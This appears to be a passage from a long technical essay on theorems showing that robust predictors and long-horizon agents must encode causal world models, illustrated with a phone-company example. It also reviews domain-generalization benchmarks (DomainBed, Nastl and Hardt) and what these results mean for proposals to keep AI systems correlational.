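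Proposals to keep AI systems harmless often try to replace agents with predictors, but the theorem covers both. Its "decision" can be a label, a number or a forecast. Richens and Everitt say that all standard classification and regression tasks meet the first assumption, that the decision doesn't affect the environment, as do generative tasks where the output doesn't enter the training set. Their main theorems fit predictors better than agents, since most agents do affect their environment. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) later extended the result to decisions that affect the environment, and *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025) proved a related result for goals that take several steps.

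The original theorem does not cover forecasts that influence what they describe, because they break its first assumption in the same way that an agent's action does.

The theorem also limits what a developer can achieve by restricting the training data. The two phone companies have the same records but different switching points. A system trained only on those records will place the same bets at both, so it must be wrong about some shifts at one of them. Richens and Everitt write that transferring to new conditions "contains a hidden causal discovery problem".

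A little information from the new conditions may be enough to solve the problem, even if it includes no outcomes. Suppose each company repairs all its lines and gives the developer only the new call records. At the first company, the share of customers who call falls from 24% to 10%, because faults were causing most of the calls. At the second it stays at 24%, because customers there call for other reasons. The developer can then tell the companies apart without knowing which customers left. A developer who wanted to withhold causal knowledge from a system would have to withhold such records too, and the system would then lose its guarantee of robustness.

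### The good regulator theorem

An older and better-known result of this kind comes from *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, in which Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed to show that control requires making a model. They defined a regulator as something that responds to a system's states to keep the outcomes as constant as possible, and they measured constancy by the outcomes' entropy. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* gives the thermostat as the typical example.

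Conant and Ashby's proof starts by supposing that in some state an optimal regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another, and that the two lead to different outcomes. The regulator could then make the outcomes more constant by shifting towards the action whose outcome is already more common, so it wasn't optimal. All the actions an optimal regulator uses in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it would do equally well using only one of them. The simplest optimal regulator thus has one fixed action for each state, and Conant and Ashby call it a model of the system in this sense. They acknowledge that other regulators might do equally well without being models, but describe these as "unnecessarily complex".

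This is a very weak sense of "model". A repair desk that sends an engineer to every faulty line and to no others would qualify, even if nobody there knew what causes faults or what faults do to customers. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that a regulator that just copied the system's state to its output would also qualify. He also notes that the proof assumes the regulator has perfect information about the state, so the regulator has nothing to reconstruct.

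Wentworth proposed conditions under which a regulator must store a model. The regulator receives information in two stages, and has to choose what to keep from the first before it learns in the second which of many decision problems it faces. To decide optimally in all of them while storing as little as possible, it must store something equivalent to the probabilities of the system's possible states, given the first-stage information.

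Richens and Everitt describe their theorem as a more precise, causal version of the good regulator theorem. Conant and Ashby assumed that the frequencies of the system's states stay the same, or change slowly enough for the regulator to be adjusted. Richens and Everitt derive their result by requiring good decisions under many different shifts, much as Wentworth derives his by requiring good decisions in many different problems. Richens and Everitt's model covers the effects of interventions, unlike Wentworth's. But Wentworth's theorem is about what the regulator stores, while theirs is only about what an observer can infer from an agent's decisions.

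### What the system has to contain

Richens and Everitt say that a sufficiently robust system has "learned" a causal model. More precisely, they prove that its policy is "informationally equivalent" to one, meaning that any question that can be answered from the causal model can also be answered from the policy. The proof doesn't show that the system contains a separate model and consults it to make decisions.

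For the phone company's bets, a system could store the switching points in the table, along with others like them and a rule for combining them. It would satisfy the theorem without ever representing an arrow from faults to departures. For this reason, *Summary of robust agents learn causal world model* calls the title of the paper it summarizes misleading. It compares the result to the theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which shows that if someone's choices between gambles are consistent in certain ways, an observer can assign them a utility function. That theorem doesn't show that the person calculates with a utility function in their head.

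According to the summary, the recovered model also depends on which variables the observer picks. Questioning the same system about sodium intake and blood pressure would yield a different causal graph than questioning it about diet and life expectancy. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* similarly treats a regulator's model as something an observer imposes on the system from outside.

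This objection helps the proposal to withhold causal knowledge less than it might seem to. If a system's answers reveal the causal model, anyone who can ask it about enough hypothetical shifts can extract the model and use it elsewhere, provided they know the relevant variables and how the system's decisions are scored. The proof assumes that both are known. The system might technically comply with the restriction on representation, but a person or a scaffold could still get the causal knowledge from its answers.

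The distinction matters more for predicting what the system will do unprompted. A system that only places good bets may never use the causal information in those bets for anything else, and the theorem gives no reason to expect it to.

### How this differs from the robustness customers need

The theorem requires low regret under interventions on *every* variable in the environment, and under all mixtures of those interventions. Mixing interventions can produce any joint distribution of the variables, so the phone company's system must bet well under every possible joint distribution of faults, calls and departures.

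A real company would have a few changes in mind, such as making everyone ring, closing the helpline or repairing the lines. Fewer than half of customers leave under each of these changes at both companies, so a system that always bets on "stays" would have zero regret without any causal knowledge. The observer could recover the causal model only by mixing in do(leave), which pushed the departure rate past one half. At the switching point for do(call), the company would be cancelling 42% of its contracts at random, and buyers are unlikely to ask for a system that can handle that.

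A system needs more knowledge to make finer decisions. Suppose a wrong bet on "stays" loses four times as much as a wrong bet on "leaves". Then "leaves" is the better bet whenever the chance of leaving is above 20%. If everyone has to ring, the system should now bet on "stays" at the first company, where 14% leave, and on "leaves" at the second, where 35% do. To get both right, it has to know something about the effect of calls. A system that forecasts probabilities needs to know even more, because its forecast under do(call) has to be close to the true figure. Even then, it wouldn't need to know whether faults cause calls to be robust to changes in calls.

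This fits what Richens and Everitt expect for smaller sets of shifts. They think an observer could still recover some causal knowledge, though less than the full model, but they do not prove it.

How much regret a contract allows also matters. When the company asked a random 24% of customers to ring, last year's predictor gave nearly everyone the wrong forecast. But its average squared error was 0.134, compared with 0.120 for the best possible forecast. A contract that required an average squared error within 15% of the best possible would therefore accept the predictor, even though it relies on a spurious correlation that no longer holds.

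The theorem also assumes that the system knows which shift has happened. This is realistic for a doctor who moves to a new ward, knows what treatment the patients there have had, and must make good decisions without first experimenting on them. It is less realistic for a scan classifier, which usually has no input indicating a new scanner. The LessWrong summary raised this objection, and one of the paper's authors replied in the comments that adapting to an unknown shift is strictly harder. Any system that could do it must therefore have the same causal knowledge.

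That reply is logically sound, but it may apply to very few systems. In the bets with hidden inputs, a system that isn't told about the shift must place the same bet every time, so it can't keep its regret low across all the mixtures. Language models are more promising because a user can describe a shift to them in words. The summary suggests questioning them this way to recover their implied beliefs about causes.

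Retraining also weakens the conclusion. If the phone company retrains its predictor each month on the latest records, then after a month or so of bad forecasts the predictor will learn that callers leave at the same rate as everyone else. The theorem still applies to a procedure that performs well after every shift, but it then applies to the system together with the new data from each shift, and the causal information may be in that data. A purely correlational system could therefore be adequate for a customer who can wait for fresh records.

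The strong form of robustness would be most worrying in predictors of human behaviour. If the way staff talk to customers affects whether those customers leave, it is an ancestor of the score. A system that bet well under every change to every ancestor would need information about which kinds of talk persuade customers to stay. Someone who only wanted the forecasts to stay accurate after a new fault-reporting app was introduced would not be asking for that information, and the theorem alone doesn't show that the system would need it to meet their request.

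## How far the theorem extends, and which systems escape it

An agent that acts on the world seems to need causal knowledge even if its environment never changes, because it has to know what its actions will do. The 2024 theorem concerns systems that cope with changes in their environment, so it doesn't settle how much causal knowledge this agent needs. Several researchers have since studied agents that have to achieve many different goals in one unchanging environment. How much such an agent must know depends mainly on how far into the future its goals extend, and an agent concerned only with the next step needs to know little.

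### Agents that pursue many goals

Suppose a phone company puts an agent in charge of a customer's line. Each month the agent either resets the line or waits. A reset clears a fault with probability 0.3, and a fault clears by itself with probability 0.1 if the agent waits. A working line develops a fault with probability 0.2, whatever the agent does. These are *transition probabilities*, the chances that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state. They describe the effects of the agent's interventions, so they belong to Pearl's second level.

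Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent must encode these probabilities if it is good enough at a wide range of goals. They assume that there are finitely many states, that the probabilities never change, and that the agent can see which state it is in, can get from any state to any other, and never chooses at random. A goal is either a series of sub-goals, such as reaching a certain state next month or eventually, or a choice between several such series. Its *depth*, d, is the number of sub-goals in the longest series.

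The agent doesn't have to be optimal. It has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth d, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. An observer who sees only its choices can then estimate each transition probability P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((d − 1)(1 − δ))).

For any δ below 1, this limit shrinks towards zero as the goals get deeper. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as it could must therefore encode an accurate model if it maintains that rate on very deep goals. At a depth of 4,001, the estimate for resets could be wrong by at most about 0.03.

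To find out how often resets work, the observer gives the agent an either-or goal. The agent must reset the faulty line 20 times, waiting for a new fault whenever a reset succeeds, and must choose in advance whether its target is at most k successes or more than k. It signals its choice with its first action, resetting the line for "at most k" or waiting a month for "more than k". It can't influence how many resets succeed, so it does best by choosing the more likely target.

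When k is 5, the more likely target is "more than 5", with probability 0.58. When k is 6, it is "at most 6", with probability 0.61. An optimal agent therefore switches at 6, and the observer divides 6 by 20 to get an estimate of 0.3. This estimate happens to be exact, but with 20 resets, an estimate from an optimal agent's switch is always within 0.05 of the true value. An agent with a failure rate of 50% could switch at 5, 6 or 7, which would give an estimate between 0.25 and 0.35.

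A long-horizon agent may do its job well and still not know about a rare harm. Suppose one reset in 100 cuts off a neighbour's line. Over 20 resets, this will probably never happen, so the agent would always choose "at most k" and the observer would estimate the probability as zero. Only goals with at least 69 resets would force an optimal agent to choose differently.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 random steps and tried to recover the transition probabilities from the agents' choices alone. With goals of depth 100 or more, the average error fell from about 0.16 for the least trained agents to about 0.03 for the most trained. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for any of them, but the procedure still worked. The experiment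 supports the recovery method, but it doesn't show that other kinds of training lead to a world model, because the researchers had built these agents to learn an explicit model and plan with it.

This theorem requires less causal knowledge than the 2024 one. Suppose the agent's monthly records include whether the line was faulty and whether the customer called. To plan its resets, the agent needs the joint probabilities of faults and calls after each action. It doesn't need to learn whether faults cause calls or calls cause faults, because almost any set of transition probabilities is compatible with both. A predictor that has to stay accurate when the company closes the helpline needs this information, and so would the agent if closing the helpline were one of its own actions.

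What an agent must know therefore depends on what it can do. An agent that only resets lines need not know anything about people, but one that pursues long-term goals by sending messages to customers has to know how customers respond to them.

### Random choices, hidden states and average scores

Real agents often choose partly at random and rarely see the whole state of the world. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases. For agents that choose at random, the proof requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin between the two targets would achieve at least half the best possible success rate, and an observer would learn nothing from its choices. Below that limit, the agent has to favour the likelier target when one is much likelier than the other, so the observer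 can still locate the switch, though less precisely.

Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. The proof by Richens and colleagues uses goals that combine many alternative sequences, since 6 successes in 20 resets can occur in 38,760 orders. For an agent that doesn't choose at random, two sequences are enough. The observer can ask it to choose between one successful reset and a run of failures. With a success rate of 0.3, three failures in a row have probability 0.34 and four have probability 0.24, so an optimal agent chooses three failures over one success, but one success over four failures. These two choices place the success rate between about 0.28 and 0.32.

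The extension to hidden states is odder because it holds even if the agent sees nothing, and such an agent seems unable to gather the knowledge the theorem implies it has. Cifuentes explains that the test goals have no time limit, so only the agent's first choice requires knowledge. It can then act at random and still achieve the goals as well as possible. The theorem shows what an optimal agent would have to know, but not how the agent could learn it. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for taking too long might make the result false.

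The result also depends on judging success by the real state of the line. If the goal were to make a status display show "working", and the display always showed that, the agent could succeed every time without any information about the lines. Such a system would escape the requirement, but a customer who pays for working lines would be unlikely to accept it.

Both papers require the agent to do reasonably well on every goal of the relevant type. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires only that the agent's regret is low on average. The proof relies on the fact that a wrong choice causes large regret when the two targets' probabilities are far apart. If one target has probability 0.8 and the other 0.2, choosing the wrong one reduces the success rate by 75% relative to the best achievable. An agent whose average regret on such goals is 3% can therefore choose wrongly at most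 4% of the time. Nayebi uses this to bound the average error of the recovered probabilities, and the bound tightens as goals get longer and regret falls.

This partly answers the earlier objection about average performance, but the agent might still have learned almost nothing about one unusual type of line. Nayebi's average also weights every combination of state, action and outcome equally, while a developer's tests usually give more weight to common situations.

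Nayebi shows that the recovered knowledge extends only to Pearl's second level. From the agent's choices, the observer can learn that resets clear 30% of faults and waiting clears 10%, but not whether a particular line that recovered after a reset would have recovered anyway.

Nayebi considers agents with a limited view that bet on what they will observe after a given series of actions. Such an agent needs a memory to bet well. Suppose two lines look identical today, but one has failed after every previous reset and the other has always recovered. An agent that can't tell their histories apart must bet badly on at least one of them. Bets at even odds don't reveal the agent's probabilities, since an event with a probability of 0.6 leads to the same bet as one with 0.9. The observer can recover the probabilities by varying the odds, letting the agent choose between the event and a lottery with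 a known chance of winning. Ten lotteries with evenly spaced chances of winning are enough to keep the typical error of an optimal agent's estimates within 0.05.

### One goal instead of many

All these results concern agents that are good at a wide variety of tasks. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) relaxes this requirement and proves that agents competent across a particular distribution of tasks encode a partial world model, covering the abstract actions available to them.

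Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, go further and consider an agent with a single goal. They find the goals used by Richens and colleagues unnatural, and replace them with the standard goal in reinforcement learning, which is to collect as much reward as possible over time. The agent sees the state, has no memory and never chooses at random, so its policy is a list with one action for each state.

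With m actions and n states, there are mⁿ such lists. Harwood and colleagues start from complete ignorance, treating all possible sets of transition probabilities as equally likely. Relabelling the actions turns an environment where one list is best into one where another is best, so each list is best in an equal share of environments. Ties are rare enough to ignore. Learning which list is best therefore narrows the possibilities by a factor of mⁿ, which gives n log₂ m bits of information.

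For the phone company's agent, that is 2 bits, which identify the better action for a faulty line and for a working one. (The example is one of the rare ties, because the agent's actions don't affect a working line.) With 20 states and 5 actions, it is about 46 bits, while a full model has 1,900 independent probabilities. An optimal agent with one goal therefore has to contain some information about its environment, but only a tiny part of a world model. Harwood and colleagues proved this only for optimal agents and left nearly optimal ones to future work.

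### The exemption for next-step agents

The error bound of Richens and colleagues is useless for goals of depth 1. This could have been a weakness of their proof, so they examined agents concerned only with the next step. They proved that even an agent optimal for every next-step goal need not have learned the transition probabilities, and that no one can infer anything about the size of any individual probability from its choices.

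This is because such an agent only needs to rank its options. If it has to get a faulty line working by next month, it should reset the line, because resetting works with probability 0.3 and waiting with probability 0.1. The rule "if the line is faulty, reset it" would also be optimal if the figures were 90% and 80%, or 2% and 1%. Longer goals reveal more because the agent has to compare the chances of, say, one success and four failures in a row, and which is more likely depends on how large the probability of success is.

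For safety, this is the most important exemption, because an agent that never gives anything up now for a later benefit has no reason to acquire money or access for later use. But it's narrower than it looks, because ranking actions correctly requires some causal knowledge. Suppose the company's engineers used to reset only the lines with minor faults, which tend to clear up by themselves. The records would show lines recovering more often after a reset even if resets did nothing. An agent that followed the correlation could choose the wrong action. To be optimal, it has to know which action works better, although it may not know how well either works.

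The exemption also disappears if the agent has to choose between an uncertain action and one with known odds. If the company can send an engineer who succeeds a known proportion of the time, the agent should send the engineer when that proportion is above 0.3, the success rate of resets, and try a reset when it is below. An agent that chose correctly for every possible proportion would reveal the success rate of resets, just as in Nayebi's lotteries, although each choice concerns only the next step. A system that has to forecast the chance that a reset will work also needs to know that rate.

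The exemption also does not cover agents that must keep working when the environment changes. The 2024 theorem involves only one-step bets, and a system that makes them well under a large enough set of shifts still has to encode a causal model.

A company could honestly sell a next-step agent for work where someone can judge each action immediately and conditions stay much the same, such as choosing resets on an existing network. It couldn't honestly promise that the agent would still choose well after an equipment upgrade, or sell it for planning maintenance. Suppose replacing the cable puts a faulty line out of service for a month but then keeps it working for years. A next-step agent would never replace the cable, because a reset has a 30% chance of getting the line working next month and a replacement has none. Over the next 12 months, monthly resets would give the customer about 6.6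 months of service on average, compared with 11 months for a replacement.

### Encoding a model and using it

Like the 2024 result, the theorem of Richens and colleagues proves only that the agent's policy encodes a model. They caution that the agent need not use this model for anything, such as planning. Suppose an engineer who knows all the transition probabilities works out the best responses to thousands of goals and writes them in a manual, which a clerk follows without understanding it. An observer could recover the success rate of resets from the clerk's choices, even though the clerk has never planned anything. The engineer did the planning beforehand, and training could do the same for a neural network.

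This distinction is only slightly reassuring about an agent. The clerk does as well as a skilled planner on the goals in the manual, including goals that someone should have refused. On goals the manual leaves out, the clerk is stuck and a planner isn't, but a planning program could still use the probabilities recovered from the clerk's choices. The distinction matters more for a predictor, because there may never be a process that searches its causal knowledge for useful interventions.

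Poor performance doesn't show that a system lacks causal knowledge. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent could learn a good model and still fail at its goals because it plans badly, in which case their procedure might not find the model. A developer who wanted to certify that a system had no causal knowledge would therefore need to examine its internal workings as well as its performance.

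### What each kind of system provably needs

The theorems give different minimum requirements for different kinds of system:

| System and task | Causal knowledge it provably needs | What it can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow classifier: labels cases while conditions stay the same | None | All causal knowledge, since observed frequencies are enough |
| Next-step optimiser: picks the best immediate action in a fixed environment | Which action works best in each state | How likely any outcome is |
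| Optimal agent with a single long-term reward | Which action is best in each state, or n log₂ m bits (Harwood and colleagues) | Most of the transition probabilities |
| Long-horizon agent: achieves many multi-step goals in a fixed environment | The approximate effects of its own actions (Richens and colleagues) | Rare effects, and the causal links between things that change together |
| Robust predictor: makes near-optimal decisions under all the shifts in the 2024 theorem | An approximate causal model of everything that affects its score (Richens and Everitt) | What would have happened in a particular past case |

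These are minimum requirements, and a real system may have learned much more than its task demands. If a company used a large language model only to sort complaints by topic, which a narrow classifier could do, the model would still retain whatever it had learned about causes.

The theorems also can't show what training produces. Each one assumes that a system performs well and derives what it must then encode. Whether training gets a system to that level depends on the data and the training method. Richens and colleagues think reaching it may often be impossible in practice, because nobody can learn an accurate model of some parts of the world. In such areas there is no guarantee that an agent will succeed at long tasks, and the agent would have to keep learning as it worked.

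A theorem also cannot establish how much robustness anyone wants. A hospital that will pay for retraining whenever it buys a new scanner needs only a narrow classifier, but one that wants the product to work on any future scanner needs something closer to a robust predictor.

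## Experiments on whether causal predictors hold up better in new settings

The theorems establish what a system must encode if it performs well under every change of a certain kind, but they don't show that predictors built on causes do better under the changes that happen when a product moves to a new city or hospital. Large comparisons in 2020 and 2024 did not find the advantage that many machine learning researchers had expected. Later work has tried to find out when causal predictors do better, which depends mainly on how severe the change is and whether the developer has any data from the new setting.

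### Looking for relations that stay the same

Causal predictors are expected to hold up better because the relation between an outcome and its direct causes is assumed to stay the same whatever else changes, provided the predictor includes every direct cause and nobody interferes with the outcome directly. When the phone company began asking random customers to call, the link between faults and departures stayed the same, but calls no longer predicted departures.

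A developer with data from several settings, or *domains*, could therefore look for relations that are the same in all of them. Invariant causal prediction, which Jonas Peters and colleagues introduced in 2016, tests every possible set of features in this way and returns the features that all the passing sets share. It needs varied data. In the phone company's records, the leaving rate is 14% in both years, so a predictor with no features passes the test and the method returns nothing. If repairs halved the fault rate in a third year, the leaving rate would fall to 9.5%. The predictor with no features would then fail, and the method would correctly identify faults as a cause.

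*Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), from 2019, extends the idea to images and other data where nobody can list the relevant features in advance. The system learns a function φ that extracts features from the input and a rule w that turns those features into a prediction. If Rₑ is the average error in domain e, the two must satisfy

w ∈ argmin_v Rₑ(v ∘ φ) for every training domain e.

This means that no other rule v would use the same features better in any of the domains. Training looks for a pair that roughly meets this condition and has a low total error. If φ extracts calls, no rule qualifies, because the best one changes between the two years. If φ extracts faults, the qualifying rule forecasts 50% for a faulty line and 5% for a working one.

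### Two comparisons that went against causal methods

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared IRM, which they had helped to invent, with ordinary training and seven other methods. Their test bed, DomainBed, has seven collections of images, each divided into domains. In one collection, for example, the domains include photographs and cartoons of the same kinds of objects. They hid one domain at a time, trained on the others and measured accuracy on the hidden one. Every method got 20 attempts at tuning, and they ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 neural networks in total.

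Ordinary training minimises the total error on all the training examples. Models trained this way averaged 67.0% accuracy, compared with 66.0% for IRM and 67.2% for the best method. For the conference version, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) extended the comparison to fourteen algorithms and 58,000 models. No method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point, and none of the improvements was statistically significant.

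IRM did much better than ordinary training on one collection, Colored MNIST, when the researchers tuned the methods on data from the hidden domain. Colored MNIST consists of handwritten digits with artificial colours, and the relation between colour and label changes from domain to domain. With this tuning, IRM scored 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%. When the researchers tuned on data from the training domains instead, both scored about 52%. IRM therefore helped where a spurious relation changed by design, but only with some information about the new domain. In the other six collections, the domain changes how the images look but probably not which label is right for a given image, so IRM had less to correct.

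The ordinary training in this comparison also included some human judgement about causes. The researchers randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured the training images, except for the digits. This teaches a network to ignore position and colour, and they describe it as a way of removing features. Choosing to recolour the images involves judging that colour has little to do with what an object is.

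Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, attribute the failure to a shortage of training domains. The guarantee behind methods like IRM requires domains varied enough to cover every combination of causal and spurious features, which nobody can verify from only a handful of domains. They note that combining several trained networks, or averaging their weights, has outperformed ordinary training by a large margin. Neither technique is explicitly causal, but the researchers think both work partly by helping the model keep the causal information in its input.

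Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested the hypothesis more directly by picking out the causes themselves. They used 16 prediction tasks based on tabular data about health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For diabetes, they classified sex, education, marital status and former smoking as causal. They classified obesity and diet as only arguably causal, because a diagnosis can change how people eat. They classified high blood pressure as an effect of the disease. They then trained 42,000 models on the different groups of features and on all the features together.

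Models with all the features were the most accurate in all 16 tasks, within the margin of error, both in the training domains and in the new one. Predicting deaths in hospital was the only task where models with just the causal features lost less accuracy in the new domain, and they did so by giving the most common answer. In the five tasks where the data included clear effects of the outcome, adding these effects to the causes improved accuracy in the new domain. IRM and four similar methods did no better than standard models trained on the arguably causal features.

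The causal models used few features. For predicting hospital deaths, Nastl and Hardt counted only 5 of 7,491 features as causal, and they acknowledge that their strict criteria may have excluded real causes. But they also tried 500 random subsets of features for each task, and almost none clearly beat the full set. The exceptions all came from predicting whether a pupil answers a question correctly. Accuracy on that task improved without the feature that records which skill the question tests, even though that skill is almost certainly a cause of the outcome.

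They offer a simple explanation for their results. If domains differ only in how common each combination of features is, the best classifier for one domain is also the best for the others. Suppose the phone company expands to a city with more faulty lines, but customers with a given record are as likely to leave as before. The most accurate predictor in the old city will then also be the most accurate in the new one, whether or not it relies on causes.

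### Why the extra features helped

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, re-examined three of these tasks where causal features had done especially badly. They used Nastl and Hardt's plots of how much each feature's relation to the outcome changed between domains. Many of the largest changes were for features labelled causal, such as place of birth and race in the task of predicting income. Many features not labelled causal had a nearly constant relation to the outcome, so a model with all the features could rely on stable relations that the causal model did not have.

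Machlanski and colleagues conclude that the labels were wrong or that there were unmeasured confounders. They criticise the original study for not checking whether relations were stable before choosing the causal features. But if a feature counts as causal only when its relation to the outcome is stable, the claim that causal predictors are stable is true by definition. Nastl and Hardt suggest another explanation, that causal relations vary from place to place. For example, smaller classes improved teaching in Tennessee but helped much less in California.

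This is consistent with the theory, which predicts stability only for a complete set of causes. If class size works through something else, such as the supply of good teachers, its effect will vary with that supply. But a developer rarely knows that the list of causes is complete, and the theory guarantees little when it isn't.

*When Shifts Happen* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2026) also blames hidden confounders, and explains how non-causal features can compensate for them. Suppose old cables cause both faults and slow service, and slow service also drives customers away. If another city has more old cables, the share of customers with a fault who leave will differ there. A company that doesn't record the age of its cables can't correct for this directly, but complaints about speed would reveal which customers have old ones. Including the complaints makes forecasts of who will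 leave more stable, even if complaining doesn't cause anyone to leave.

Reddy and colleagues tested models on Nastl and Hardt's groups of features. In new domains, boosted decision trees were 69.9% accurate with causal features, 76.7% with arguably causal ones and 77.0% with all features. Nearly all the improvement came from adding the arguably causal features, so the strict selection of causal features may have left out important causes. A neural network did slightly better with the arguably causal features (73.8%) than with all features (73.3%).

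To show when causal features do help, Machlanski and colleagues generated artificial data in which the outcome was ax + s(b·r) plus noise, where x is the causal feature, r stands for the other features, and s is the strength of their relation to the outcome. They trained the models on data with s = 1. The model using all the features predicted better when s was still 1 in the test data, and the model using only x predicted better when s was −1. If the other features are unrelated to x, the model using only x predicts better when s is below one half, because ignoring r adds an error proportional to s², while relying on the relation learned in training adds one proportional to (1 − s)².

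This shows that a developer should drop features whose relation to the outcome is about to weaken badly or reverse. It doesn't show that those features will usually be the non-causal ones, since the researchers decided which relation would change. Machlanski and colleagues accordingly expect causal features to help under fairly specific conditions:

- The data include all the important causes, without too much measurement noise.
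- The non-causal relations are unstable across the domains in question.
- The shift is large enough to cancel the advantage that those relations normally give.

### How large a shift has to be

Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, work out what a large enough shift means in an example based on skin cancer. Two causes add up to the outcome, apart from random noise, and each of two symptoms equals the outcome plus its own noise. In a new population, both causes and one symptom rise by an amount t for reasons unrelated to the disease, while the other symptom keeps its old relation to it. With t measured in standard deviations of the noise, the average squared errors are:

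| Predictor | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Causes and the stable symptom | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All features, trained on the old population | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 1.33 |
| All features, corrected for the shift | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The error in the third row is 1/3 + t²/9. A predictor that uses only the causes has a lower error when t is above about 2.45. A predictor that also uses the stable symptom has a lower error when t is above about 1.22, but to build one the developer has to know which symptom will stay stable, and data from the old population can't establish that, however much of it there is.

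A few labelled cases from the new population can show which predictor is better there, and Kostin and colleagues derive how many are needed. The number is roughly proportional to 1/Δ, where Δ is the difference in error between the competing predictors, and has a minimum that grows with the number of features. With many fewer cases, no method can reliably exploit the better predictor. In the example, Δ is 0.83 at t = 3 and 0.083 at t = 1.5, so the smaller shift requires about ten times as many cases. Causal knowledge reduces the number of predictors to choose between, and so the number of cases needed.

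In simulations with only four or eight labelled cases, causal knowledge mattered most for medium shifts. For small shifts, the procedure selected the model with all the features, with or without causal knowledge. For large shifts, it found the stable predictor even when it started with all 16 subsets of the features as candidates and no causal knowledge. For medium shifts, four cases were too few to rule out the unstable predictors, and the procedure generally did worse with more candidates. A developer who can collect a few outcomes after a drastic change may therefore not need to know the causes beforehand.

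The example also shows how a search for causes can fail. If the training domains differ only in the first cause, invariant causal prediction identifies that cause but misses the second, and the resulting predictor gets worse without limit as t grows. Kostin and colleagues found a more basic failure in real gene-activity data, where the method accepted no set of features.

### Why the benchmarks don't contradict the theorem

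The results that had raised hopes for causal predictors are about the worst case. Nastl and Hardt restate one of them. If the new domain differs only through interventions on the features, a predictor that uses all the causes has the lowest worst-case error any predictor can achieve across all such interventions, however large. But it can have much higher error than other predictors when nothing changes. In the skin cancer example, the predictor that uses only the causes then has three times the error of the full model.

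Causal methods have done better in tests that look for severe changes. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) presents a method based on causal graphs. Its average accuracy across domains was only competitive with its rivals', but it beat them all when each method was scored on its worst domain. *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023) describes a case study of smoking and lung cancer in which two models learned from the same observational data. The model with all the features was slightly better at predicting the results of another observational study, but the model with only causal features was better at predicting those of a randomised trial, where the researchers intervene.

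Richens and Everitt's theorem also concerns severe changes, since it requires low regret under all local interventions and their mixtures. DomainBed and the study by Nastl and Hardt measure accuracy under the shifts that happen to be in their datasets, which are mostly mild. A predictor can do well on those shifts and still fall far short of what the theorem requires.

The two literatures also use the word "causal" differently. In the benchmarks, a causal predictor is one whose inputs are causes of the outcome. Its performance may be steady across shifts without being close to optimal. In the skin cancer example, its regret is 0.67 at every shift, because its error is 1 where 0.33 is achievable. The system described by the theorem would match the last row of the table without any labelled cases from the new population. If told that one symptom now reads t higher for reasons unrelated to the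 disease, it would subtract t and continue to use all four features. It needs causal knowledge to do this, because the symptom also rises when the disease becomes more common, and in that case it shouldn't subtract anything. Comparing causal features with all features therefore doesn't test the theorem, since a system with a full causal model would often use all the features too.

The benchmarks show which predictors are worth building for ordinary changes, at least for images and tables of the kinds tested. They can't show how accurate the best models would be after a reversal that isn't in the data. They also measured only accuracy, so they leave open whether those models had learned anything about causes. The artificial examples show exactly when causal knowledge helps, but not how often real shifts are large enough for it to help.

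This means that the demand for robustness pushes systems only weakly towards causal models in much of ordinary practice. A developer who chooses models by their average accuracy in a few held-out domains has little reason to prefer a causal method, and would lose accuracy by using one on Nastl and Hardt's tasks. A correlational system could satisfy this developer's customers, so the demand for robustness gives the developer no reason to abandon the safety proposal.

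The push becomes strong when a customer wants nearly the best possible performance after a large change and can't supply outcomes from the new setting beforehand. In the skin cancer example, ordinary training has a regret of at most 0.11 if the contract covers shifts up to t = 1, but up to 1.0 if it covers shifts up to t = 3. A test at t = 1 would favour ordinary training over both uncorrected predictors that use causes, so the customer couldn't rely on good results under mild shifts to choose a system for severe ones.

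## Tests of what language models learn about causes

The safety proposal depends more on what a model has learned about causes than on how accurate it is. Developers begin building a large language model by training it to predict the next word in a vast collection of text. If training on prediction alone kept a system correlational, they would not need to do anything more to restrict it.

### What passive data can contain

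The causal hierarchy theorem limits what observation alone can establish, but it doesn't guarantee that a language model will learn only correlations, because some of the text it is trained on reports what happened when people intervened. Suppose a manager writes in a trade magazine that a phone company closed its helpline in March and that 14% of customers left, the same as in other months. To predict the figure in that sentence, a model has to learn the result of an intervention. The data are passive only in the sense that the model didn't choose or carry out the experiment.

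Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, tested whether a system can also learn from such data how to experiment. They reasoned that a good strategy has two stages. The system first intervenes on every variable in turn, following a fixed routine that it can copy from examples. This gives it all the information it needs for the second stage, picking the intervention that best serves its goal.

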